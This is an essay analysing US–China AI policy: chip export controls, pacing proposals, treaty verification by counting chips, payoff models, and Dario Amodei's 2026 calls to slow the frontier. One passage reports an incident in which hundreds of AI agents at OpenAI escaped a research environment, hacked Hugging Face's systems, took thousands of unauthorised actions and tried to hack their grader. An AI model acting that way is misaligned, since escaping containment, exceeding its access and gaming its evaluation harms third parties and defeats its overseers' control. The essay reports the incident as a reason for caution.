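Talk of a race can make AI more dangerous whether or not the controls work, because American companies use it to argue against rules for themselves. Transformer gives several examples. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the 2025 AI Action Plan. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, called it "an open secret in DC" that attaching the word China to anything gets it done.

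The language has effects in China too. Sacks was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

A commentary in Fortune (2026) calls the "AI race" a misnomer and accuses Amodei of emphasising safety at home while stoking an arms-race narrative abroad. But many people who talk about the race want to sell China more chips. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, has argued that America wins if the world runs on American technology, including Chinese AI systems running on American chips. So ending the controls would not end the race talk, and might only change which policies people use it to justify.

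Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, and he wants democracies to have the technology to deter attacks. But he thinks "leading in AI" is too vague to guide policy. For example, America might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China uses AI in more of its factories, schools and hospitals. Or an American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October.

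In his view, a lead matters if it changes what one country can do to another, not if it only moves a country up a leaderboard. China would have a serious advantage if it could use AI to attack American weapons and infrastructure, and American systems could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that military dominance may require a very large gap, so a small lead may be worth little. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, a journal article on the research firm Rhodium Group's website, finds that governments and companies are racing without a clear idea of what winning would mean.

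Bauschard also thinks Amodei contradicts himself. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, but when he discusses China he treats the same systems as tools that obey a government. If the warning is right, winning the race would only make a superpower the first to lose control of its AI.

Amodei could answer that a buffer gives the leader time to reduce the risk, but that is true only if the leader slows down, so the argument doesn't help anyone who cites China as a reason to hurry.

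Zvi Mowshowitz and Ryan Greenblatt disliked Amodei's language about autocracies, but Mowshowitz strongly supports the controls and Greenblatt accepts that a lead can make AI safer, so neither should be counted as a critic of the controls. Amodei could meet much of their criticism by writing differently about China while asking for the same restrictions. That would not satisfy Triolo, who wants some controls eased to build confidence, or Graylin, who would narrow them to military uses and to threats such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. It might not do much to satisfy Beijing either, since the blacklists and export controls would remain.

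## The case that controls make an agreement easier

Some people who want an agreement with China also want tighter chip controls, because they expect the controls to lead to one. They think Beijing will accept limits on AI only once it expects to lose a race without them. Chris McGuire made this case in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, just before the Beijing summit of May 2026. McGuire ran US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, and earlier worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department.

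McGuire thinks the two countries will eventually have to cooperate, for example to keep terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons. But he estimated that China was only eight months behind the United States, and believed that Beijing expected to close the gap and so had no reason to accept a freeze. He pointed to the only AI safety dialogue the two governments had held, in 2024, when Washington sent technical experts to explain the shared risks and Beijing sent diplomats who complained about the chip controls.

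He therefore wants "maximum pressure". He estimates that much tighter controls could extend the American lead from 8 months to 18 or 24. He thinks Beijing would then worry enough about American AI to negotiate for even modest limits on it. He also expects China to keep such a deal, for fear that superior American AI would detect cheating.

McGuire's own historical example doesn't fit this plan very well. He writes that American–Soviet nuclear talks achieved nothing until the Cuban missile crisis, and that the first two agreements came nine months after it. The United States had been well ahead in nuclear weapons for years before the crisis, so superiority alone had not produced a treaty. McGuire reasonably doesn't want to wait for an AI version of the crisis, but his example suggests that shared fear does more to bring about an agreement than a large lead does.

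The Soviet example also makes some people in China wary. McGuire notes that Chinese military strategists think arms-control concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how long it took the superpowers to build up nuclear coordination after the crisis. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

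### An offer to go with the threat

A government that thinks this way is unlikely to sign away its chance to catch up. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib, proposes a way around this problem. It appeared in the online journal Lawfare in October 2026, after the heads of several American AI companies had called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that makes it second for good. They want the United States to be ready to throttle China, and to use that threat to win a deal that binds both countries.

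Washington would thus threaten to cut off what China needs to compete if there is no deal, with chips and chipmaking equipment the obvious candidates. It would also offer to slow down alongside China, on terms that don't keep China in second place forever. McGuire's plan contains a similar threat but a much smaller offer.

Washington can still make such a threat because it has plenty of room to tighten the controls. Chinese chip factories, for example, depend on foreign machines and repairs. But each measure Washington adopts without asking for anything in return leaves it with less to threaten. Once it has no new measures left, it can only offer to lift existing ones.

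### How much trust the controls may cost

If the two governments trust each other as little as critics of the controls believe, the threat could do more harm than good. An invented game, similar to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's but with different scores, shows what this depends on. China chooses between holding back and racing, without knowing which the United States will choose.

| Outcome | Payoff to China without controls | Payoff with controls that hurt only a racing China |
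|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 |
| China holds back, the US races | 0 | 0 |
| China races, the US holds back | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |

Let p again be Beijing's estimate of the chance that the United States will hold back. Without controls, holding back is worth 4p, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is the better choice only if p is above 2/3. Controls that reduce both racing payoffs by 1 make racing worth 1 + p, which lowers the threshold to 1/3.

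Suppose Beijing puts the chance of American restraint at 60% before the controls, so it races. If the controls lower that estimate to 40%, Beijing holds back, because 40% is above the new threshold, but if they lower it to 30%, it still races. Had the estimate fallen from 75% to 30%, the controls would have prevented a deal that was otherwise possible. In general, controls that reduce the racing payoffs by c lower the threshold by c/3, so they help only if they lower Beijing's estimate by less than c/3.

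This assumes that controls hurt China only when it races. If they lower China's payoff by 1 whatever it does, holding back is worth 4p − 1, racing is worth 1 + p, and the threshold goes back to 2/3. The controls then reduce some trust without making China more willing to hold back. This supports the common objection that controls give the US no leverage if it doesn't intend to trade them away. Controls push China towards a deal only if a deal would end them, or if chips matter much less to a country that has stopped racing. The second condition is partly true, since a country that has agreed to limit its training runs needs fewer chips for training. But it would still want chips to run models for its companies and armed forces.

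An offer can also help. If mutual restraint brought China something extra worth 1, such as access to American models, the threshold would be 1/2 without controls and 1/4 with them. An offer also probably doesn't reduce trust.

The controls also change America's choice, because racing against a weaker rival is more attractive. If the United States has the same four payoffs that China had without controls, but with 1 added to the two for racing, then racing is worth 3 + p and holding back, at 4p, can never beat it. Adding only half a point still raises the American threshold from 67% to 83%. So the controls could make Beijing more willing to hold back but Washington less willing, and a deal needs both countries to hold back.

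### Pacing at home

*How to pace the US frontier* starts with American companies. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, published these proposals in the summer of 2026, after more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

The government could begin by ordering a temporary pause on improving frontier models, for example by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers. It could then let them resume under quotas, with perhaps 70% of their compute for outside customers, 25% for safety research that they would have to publish, and 5% for making models more capable. Alternatively, it could bar companies from using models less than nine months old to help with AI research. The group prefers a cap on risk enforced by independent assessors, but this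 would take the longest to prepare.

The AI Futures Project disputes the usual objection that China would win if American companies slowed down. It argues that China would slow too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms and models to steal. It estimates that China is 4 to 8 months behind but would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted completely. If China got close, American companies could speed up again.

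The newsletter post *America First* (2026) takes the idea further and asks whether the United States could slow AI everywhere without a treaty. Its writer calls the argument speculation and offers little evidence of how much Chinese companies depend on American models, mainly some social media posts and one researcher's rough estimate. To test the argument, somebody would need to measure how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from American models. If the share is large, slowing AI development at home is much safer than it looks, but chip controls would be a weaker way to hold China back.

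Visible pacing at home could also increase China's trust in the US, whereas the controls in the example above only reduce how much trust China needs. The AI Futures Project hopes that Beijing might follow voluntarily, because it also wants AI development to be safe. If it didn't, the group thinks that domestic pacing could gain at most a year or so of extra time, while an international agreement might gain years or even decades.

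### Plan A and countable chips

The AI Futures Project calls its international proposal Plan A. It presents the plan in *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario, which it offers as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035, when AI is about as good as the best human experts, and restart it in 2040.

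*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a deal in which each country would regulate its own companies and could check what the other was doing. If the deal broke down, the parties would destroy the compute they had built since signing it, because chips would pile up during a long pause and a country that suddenly turned them all back to research could advance extremely fast. Each country might hold kill switches for the other's data centres, or they might put new data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

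Plan A is possible only if inspectors can find the chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains why the AI Futures Project thinks they can. Few companies and factories make advanced chips, and all of them are in the United States, China or countries close to one of the two. The two governments could tell them to ship only to licensed customers and send auditors to check. Most existing chips are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, which makes them hard to hide. Inspectors would find most of the rest from Nvidia's and TSMC's sales records. The group estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips.

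If the world had ten million chips, the remaining 1.5% would be 150,000, about three times what DeepSeek reportedly owned in early 2025. The group argues that a secret project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. Checking would be fairly cheap, since the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and the system would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

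Other treaty proposals also depend on being able to count chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the number of calculations used in a training run. Because the parties don't trust each other, they would check compliance by tracking AI chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats the controls of October 2022 as the start of a non-proliferation system for chips. Its "Secure Chips Agreement" would restrict large exports of the best chips to any country unless an international inspectorate had found that the country was following its safety rules. Unlike the existing controls, this would give Beijing a stated condition under which it could buy chips.

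Enforcing today's controls would help any of these schemes. Inspectors may never find a smuggled chip, and the AI Futures Project wants governments to start now to prevent such "dark compute" from building up. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that tags that report a chip's location would make smuggling easier to stop, and that governments could later use them to monitor a pause. None of this helps with chips that Huawei makes for Chinese customers, so Plan A also needs inspectors in Chinese factories.

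A country that holds most of the world's AI chips would also host most of the inspections, a point that Americans who want a large lead rarely mention. In one scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips and a system that can do almost all remote work. China threatens war to stop further American development, and the two governments agree to slow it. Most of the monitoring then takes place in the United States, and China might receive older American models or a share of the economic gains.

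### Time to answer a cheat

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives a more formal reason to want China to have less compute. Gan models a joint pause between a leader and a follower six months behind, using figures from the AI Futures Project. If the follower cheats, the leader must find out and restart its own research before the follower overtakes it. A secret programme started at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. But compute keeps growing during the pause, so one started two years in would need only 5.7 months.

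In Gan's example, enough monitoring to deter cheating is worth its cost only while the leader has at least 6.9 months to respond. The leader has that much time for the first 18.9 months of the pause. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and the pause could not begin unless monitoring became cheaper. These figures depend on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration, but the direction is plausible because rivals closer in compute have less time to react.

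Hardware restrictions lengthen that time only a little. Gan models such a restriction as a one-quarter cut in the follower's own research speed, which adds 1.5 months to the initial 12. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader adds 2.9 months. Stopping China from copying American models and algorithms may therefore do more for a future treaty than keeping chips out of the country.

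In Gan's model, a pause also depends on what the deal offers the follower. Gan assumes that a deal would leave each country with the share of strategic control it expects to win in an open race, so a weaker follower gains less from the deal and is more tempted to cheat. In the main example, each country expects half. If the follower expects 45%, the pause holds for only 10.8 months, and if it expects 40%, for 2.9 months. Controls might therefore give Washington more time to respond to cheating while giving Beijing more reason to cheat. Goldstein and Salib's condition that a deal must not make China second for good would address this.

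In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that any offer could satisfy both Washington and Beijing. Plan A would give China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. He thinks those are the terms most likely to make Washington reject it, while Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment. Satisfying both governments is harder than counting chips. It would be easier if they feared AI more than each other, but neither has shown much sign of that.

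### Who in Washington would trade the controls

McGuire writes that any AI dialogue should be about safety alone, and that Washington should tell Beijing the talks won't cover export controls. He would use the controls to change what China fears, and doesn't propose lifting them in return for a deal. As the example showed, this works only to the extent that controls hurt China more if it races than if it cooperates.

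The Trump administration has been more willing to trade controls away, but for things other than AI commitments. It described its 2025 decision to allow H20 sales again as a bargaining chip with China. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* interprets the decision partly as an admission that Chinese pressure, through licences for critical raw materials and antitrust investigations, was working. That August the administration let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Trump had first asked for 20%, according to Bauerle Danzman's *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026). The money came from the American companies, and China made no promise about AI.

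China doesn't seem to have given anything in return for the H200 either. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that Trump won a trade truce from Xi in October 2025 without offering chips, then released the H200 six weeks later anyway. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, one contributor describes the US easing of chip controls and China's suspension of rare earth export controls as steps in a mutual de-escalation, but if that was an exchange, it was about trade.

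The two governments began discussing AI risks in earnest in September 2026, but the American side kept export controls out of the talks. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the talks excluded AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Beijing had wanted to reopen that subject more consistently than any other. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, report that the administration had "flatly rejected" the industry's calls for pacing. China's foreign ministry also objected to those calls and warned against "fear-mongering".

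Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the US side of the talks. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents, according to the Reuters report *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The report mentions no offer on chips. Days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen that month, the Commerce Department tightened the controls, closing a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American chips in foreign data centres. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. Bessent therefore has a role in both the controls and the talks, and could link them if Trump wanted him to.

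The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the administration to raise pacing at the September meeting. It thought a deal would require mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust, and that important groups might ignore pacing until one of the two governments at least treated it as possible. Supporters of the controls can reply that a later president may want a deal and would then have something to trade. But Congress could make that trade harder by writing the controls into law. If it passes the AI OVERWATCH Act this month, a president who wanted to offer Beijing Blackwell chips before mid-2028 would have to persuade Congress first.

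## How Anthropic has tried to hold both aims

Since September 2026 Amodei has asked Washington both to keep AI chips out of China and to seek an agreement with China on slowing AI. By then he had been asking for tighter chip controls for more than a year and a half. The call for a slowdown was new; in January he had described substantially slowing the technology as "fundamentally untenable".

### What changed between January and September

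Amodei held his January view mainly because he saw no way to make China slow down too. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for much stricter regulation at home but still proposed neither a slowdown nor a deal with Beijing. He wanted the United States to treat frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. Independent testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that did badly. He thought the most powerful systems might one day look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" than aircraft and might then need harsher rules, but he didn't want to propose those rules before the evidence supported them.

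For China he proposed an expanded version of his coalition of democracies. He wrote that a country with powerful AI might have the same advantage over one three years behind that Second World War Marines would have over medieval swordsmen. Members of the coalition would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny both to adversaries. They would also coordinate safety rules, defend one another with AI, and refuse to use AI for repression. Over time, the benefits of joining and the disadvantages of staying out would grow until, ideally, the whole world had joined. If some governments never did, the coalition would be well placed to "contain and outcompete" them.

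Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. Four days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, had published posts about the dangerous acceleration of AI that went viral, according to Shultz (2026) in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for his change of mind. One was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. He feared that this process, known as recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.

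His other reason was an incident at OpenAI. Hundreds of AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a research environment, hacked into another company's systems and took thousands of unauthorised actions, according to The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026), a column on a conservative opinion site. The company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei wrote that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. They did little damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He added that Anthropic had seen milder incidents of its own.

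He also explained why he had not wanted a slowdown earlier. He wrote that models in 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any serious degree, so researchers would have had little to do with the extra time, and he compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models give them plenty to study. He thought that even an extra year or two of work on alignment, or getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk.

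*Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026), which introduces a French translation of Amodei's essay, treats the essay as a change of position since January. His conclusion did change, but he had said in January that strong evidence of danger might justify stronger action, and he now thought he had some. China is harder to explain. The agents at OpenAI showed that AI was more dangerous than he had thought, but they did not make Beijing more willing to slow down or easier to check on, so he still needed an answer to his January objection.

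### The three steps

Amodei's first step is to put outside evaluators inside each frontier company. They would come from organisations such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and would have roughly the same access as an employee. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this step at once, and he asked governments to require it of the other companies. The Patriot Post reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind then followed.

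Next, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress. Amodei noted that some of this would be legally difficult and need government support, since competitors who agree to hold back can violate antitrust law. Finally, the United States and other democracies would seek whatever agreement they could get with authoritarian governments, while acknowledging how hard it is to check compliance. He did not insist on this order and expected some steps to be much harder than others.

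Puel called Anthropic's unilateral commitment a first for an AI company, but a modest one. Evaluators do not slow anything by themselves, but they help with pacing by giving each company reason to believe that its competitors are keeping to a limit. Amodei had wanted domestic law to provide that assurance in 2025.

This method would be hard to extend to China. An American evaluator with an employee's access to DeepSeek, or a Chinese evaluator with the same access to Anthropic, would see the algorithms the other government most wants to protect. Inspectors who count chips, as the AI Futures Project proposes, would learn far less about how a company builds its models. A treaty would probably need a different kind of verification from the one Anthropic has started to build.

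### How far America may slow

In September, Amodei wrote that American companies could slow down, but that any slowdown must be "limited by the lead" they hold over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more than that, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. Bauschard quotes him agreeing with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that "a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger". Amodei argued that Chinese developers would run the alignment risks that American ones were preventing, and that even if they avoided an accident, they would be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

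Amodei said the toughest dilemma for his plan was what to do if China does not slow down. His answer was to widen the lead over China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smugglers and the remote use of data centres abroad. He also wanted action against unauthorised distillation by companies in authoritarian countries, and better security at American companies to prevent theft of their models.

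The rule settles something that he had left vague in January, when he thought a buffer allowed "a slight moderation" in pace. It also lets us check how much time the plan could gain. Suppose that AI would reach a critical level after 12 more months at full American pace, the far end of his estimate for the swarm, and that China is 8 months behind, which is McGuire's figure. If the United States slows just enough for China to arrive at the same moment, then:

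months gained = (12 + 8) ÷ China's pace − 12

Here China's pace is a fraction of the full American pace. To finish with some lead left, the United States has to subtract that lead from the 8 months.

| China's pace | Months gained if China draws level | Months gained if the US stays 4 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 8 | 4 |
| Nine tenths | 10 | 6 |
| Three quarters | 15 | 9 |
| Half | 28 | 20 |

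The lead alone therefore does not give the United States the year or two that Amodei hoped for. To gain a full year, it would have to cut China's pace by about a sixth, or by a third if it wanted to stay four months ahead. The 8-month gap already reflects the existing controls, so the cut would have to come from tighter controls or from giving Chinese developers less to copy. This makes export controls a necessary part of the slowdown and explains why Amodei does not see his two requests as contradictory. The plan's success also depends on how well the controls work. If China is four months behind, the low end of the AI Futures Project's estimate, the United States would gain only four months before China, moving at full pace, caught up.

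The rule applies to a slowdown without China. With an agreement, both countries could slow by more than the American lead. But The Patriot Post reports that Amodei would accept only an agreement that was highly verifiable, or so narrow that cheating on it would not be catastrophic, because a country that secretly broke a broad agreement could tilt the world's balance of power. He gave an example of a narrow agreement around the same time, in an interview that appeared in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026). Shultz quotes him saying that the two countries could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make weapons for bioterrorism, because "Even the Chinese don't want that."

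### The November essay and the December post

In November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into proposals for Congress in a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asked for laws that would make companies assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The laws would also set speed limits to keep AI from taking over its own development entirely, and would pace the frontier more generally. By then Anthropic had begun working with evaluators, and a White House accord on superintelligence had recommended similar steps to the whole industry. Amodei summed up the third step as pursuing coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". In a footnote he praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

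Anthropic also said that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is hopelessly little. He had compared the September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revised the comparison so that the car slows only to 85. He supposes that, once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude would come before AI reached the level he fears, so the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days.

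Even that overstates the delay, because Anthropic's researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait. Amodei's own rule would allow a much longer wait, since by most estimates American companies are at least four months ahead of China. Competition with China therefore can't explain why the wait is so short. The likelier reason is competition with OpenAI and Google, which have not adopted the same limit. Amodei presented the wait as a small first step and an experiment. A larger step may be under way, since EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) links to an earlier report that Anthropic had delayed its next frontier pretraining run until at least January 2027. How much that slows the company depends on when it had planned to start the run.

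In the November essay Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also cited the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely. On 6 December he wrote on X that the American industry should not pause by itself but could join a global pause that included China, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He put the chances of China joining at "very low", but added "but we should try". Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that the pause would also have to be verifiable.

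These statements differ less than they appear to. If China joined a verified pause, the worry about authoritarian states would mostly disappear, though the pause would still delay AI's benefits. By December he seems to have thought that delay was worth accepting for more time to work on safety.

He thought it more realistic that democracies would regulate AI at home and adopt security and export measures that hold China back, while China limited its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party. EconoTimes lists the measures as national regulations, chip controls, limits on distillation and faster adoption of safeguards by AI companies. AsiaOne reports that he expected a global pause to gain an extra year or two, while EconoTimes reports that he expected these measures to do so in an optimistic scenario. By the arithmetic above, the measures could gain that much time only if they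 slowed China considerably.

In the December version, export controls help to slow AI everywhere. But Nvidia and its competitors can sell to American companies many of the chips that they may not sell to China, so controls alone might move computing power from China to the United States without reducing the world's total, and American companies would then go faster. Controls would slow AI worldwide only if American law also stopped the leading companies from using the extra chips to make their models more capable. In early December 2026, Congress was close to passing the chip bills but had passed no such law. So Washington might well adopt the half of Amodei's plan that restrains China and leave out the half that restrains American companies.

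### Replies from Beijing

Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The ministry treated a chief executive's personal essay as though it were White House policy. The Global Times, a state-owned newspaper, also gathered three Chinese researchers to criticise it. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, called the proposal groundless and hostile. He said Amodei admits that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation, but wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and models and openly seeks a wider American lead.

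Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, noted that Chinese open-source models compete with Anthropic's own. Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on robots and other embodied AI at an institute in Shenzhen, said that once a company describes AI as a technology that determines national security and the future of civilisation, it is no longer an ordinary company but "strategic infrastructure".

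Liu's remark helps explain why the ministry responded. Anthropic has spent nearly two years telling Washington that its products matter as much as weapons. Chinese officials have good reason to believe this, and to read essays by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as evidence of American intentions. Although Amodei has no power to make an American offer, he therefore affects how Beijing sees one.

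The harm may be smaller than the headlines suggest. A ministry that opposes export controls was bound to object to an essay in favor of more of them. Beijing had also agreed to the incident hotline by the time of the November essay, so the September essay did not prevent limited cooperation between the two governments.

### "A gift to China"

American hawks made the opposite complaint. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with President Trump, who said that weekend that "whoever wins AI wins". Trump accepted that there could be guardrails, but thought that "very negative forces" were raising dangers that would not come about. A month earlier, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had argued that slowing American releases by even a month could put American leadership at significant risk.

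Patriot Post columnist Geoffrey Douglas thought Amodei might be right about the risks but still rejected the plan. He pointed out that people smuggle chips, Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad, and China can steal the models. In his view, the United States would have to hold back under the plan before it could know that China would do the same.

Amodei's rule is a fairly good answer to this, because it never requires the United States to slow so much that China overtakes it. If chips leak as badly as Douglas fears, the rule allows a shorter slowdown. Theft is a bigger problem, because a stolen model could erase the lead overnight, after the United States had used up months of it by slowing down. Any slowdown would therefore have to be even shorter, or wait until American companies could protect their models.

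Douglas also objected to comparisons with Cold War arms control. A nuclear warhead is only a weapon, he wrote, while the same AI system can do peaceful and military work. This makes a ban on military AI hard to verify. A limit on all large training runs would be less affected, because inspectors would not need to know what a model was for.

### The Cold War charge

Others objected to how Amodei writes about China. Shultz welcomed the evaluators and was glad that the heads of the leading companies were talking, but accused Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War. He thought a technology company's founder should not give the US government diplomatic advice, especially advice that inflames relations with the country the United States most needs to work with on AI safety. He noted that Amodei had cheerfully told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China", and pointed out that the United States,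 with Anthropic's help, was already using AI in war.

Shultz was also unconvinced that American companies are "carefully preventing" alignment risks while Chinese ones would take them. The contrast is hard to accept because one of the two reasons Amodei's essay gives for slowing down is a serious failure at an American company. He may have meant that American companies would prevent such failures once they had slowed down. In that case the contrast is between developers that have slowed down and those that haven't, and it would apply equally to an American company that refused to slow down.

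In a 2026 letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a freelance policy adviser called it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after labels such as "authoritarian" and "grave danger". The adviser cited a study which found that describing adversaries negatively makes the public more resistant to cooperating with them against shared threats, but conceded that the study was about the public and not the leaders who make decisions. The effect might still reach leaders in a democracy, since voters or members of Congress who see China mainly as an enemy could punish a president who signed a deal.

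Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked why the company winning the race should decide its speed. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and wanted regulation to change the incentives. But Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, which it did on 19 November, and had just reported two consecutive profitable quarters. Amodei had promised that pacing would give companies time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A limit that leaves everyone's position unchanged is easy for the leader to propose. Companies further behind have reason to distrust such a limit, and China has the same reason to distrust an international one.

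### What China would get in return

Export controls are compatible with domestic caution, provided Washington imposes both, but they are harder to combine with an agreement with Beijing. Amodei wants to keep the controls whether or not Beijing signs. If it refuses, American companies may still slow down as far as their lead allows, while Chinese developers keep going with the chips they have and narrow the gap. If it signs, Chinese developers slow down too and the gap stays. A Chinese government that cares mainly about catching up would therefore do better to refuse and let the Americans slow down alone.

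If Beijing signed an agreement, American companies could slow AI development by more than their lead over China, which they couldn't do while Beijing waited. A government that feared losing control of AI, or feared an American company losing control of it, would value this. Amodei expects the Communist Party to have some of this fear, and President Xi's statements about keeping AI under human control suggest he may be right. But the fear comes from the technology, and chip controls don't increase it.

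In June Amodei offered other countries incentives to join his coalition, including chips, faster access to new medicines and a share in AI's economic benefits. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression, and Shultz cites reporting that the Chinese authorities already use AI for censorship and predictive policing. The offer might suit a country wavering between the two sides, but the present Chinese government would have to give up some of its methods of rule to join.

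Narrow agreements avoid this problem. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons, or a hotline for incidents, benefits both sides about equally and doesn't set China back in the race. Washington can pursue them while tightening chip controls. But they don't provide the slowdown in AI development that Amodei says the world now needs.

A pacing agreement would need terms that Beijing could accept. Salib thinks any deal must offer China a way out of second place, but Amodei has set conditions for China without offering one. He could propose that verified pacing would ease some controls, perhaps starting with chips suited to running models rather than training them. He has reason not to, because he is asking Congress to write the controls into law, and lawmakers may be less willing to do that if the controls' strongest supporter describes them as something to trade. He may also prefer to wait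 until tighter controls have improved America's bargaining position. But he estimated in September that a swarm able to take over the internet could exist between March and September 2027, and a shortage of chips mostly affects models that Chinese companies have yet to train.

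## Do the controls preserve the lead?

Amodei's idea of using a lead to allow a slowdown works only if the lead exists and chip controls help to keep it. In January 2025 he estimated that DeepSeek was seven to ten months behind American models. He expected that if the controls held, the gap in chips would widen and China would not have the millions of chips needed for very powerful AI. By late 2026 the gap in chips seems to have grown, but the gap in models has not, and by most measures it is slightly narrower.

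### Measuring a gap in months

Models do well on different benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems), so evaluators first need one overall score for each model. The usual method comes from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each problem a difficulty δ, and assumes that

probability that the model solves the problem = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer finds the models' abilities and the tests' difficulties that best fit all the results, so a model that took harder tests isn't penalized for a lower percentage score. Evaluators plot the abilities against release dates and work out how much earlier American models had reached the level of a given Chinese model.

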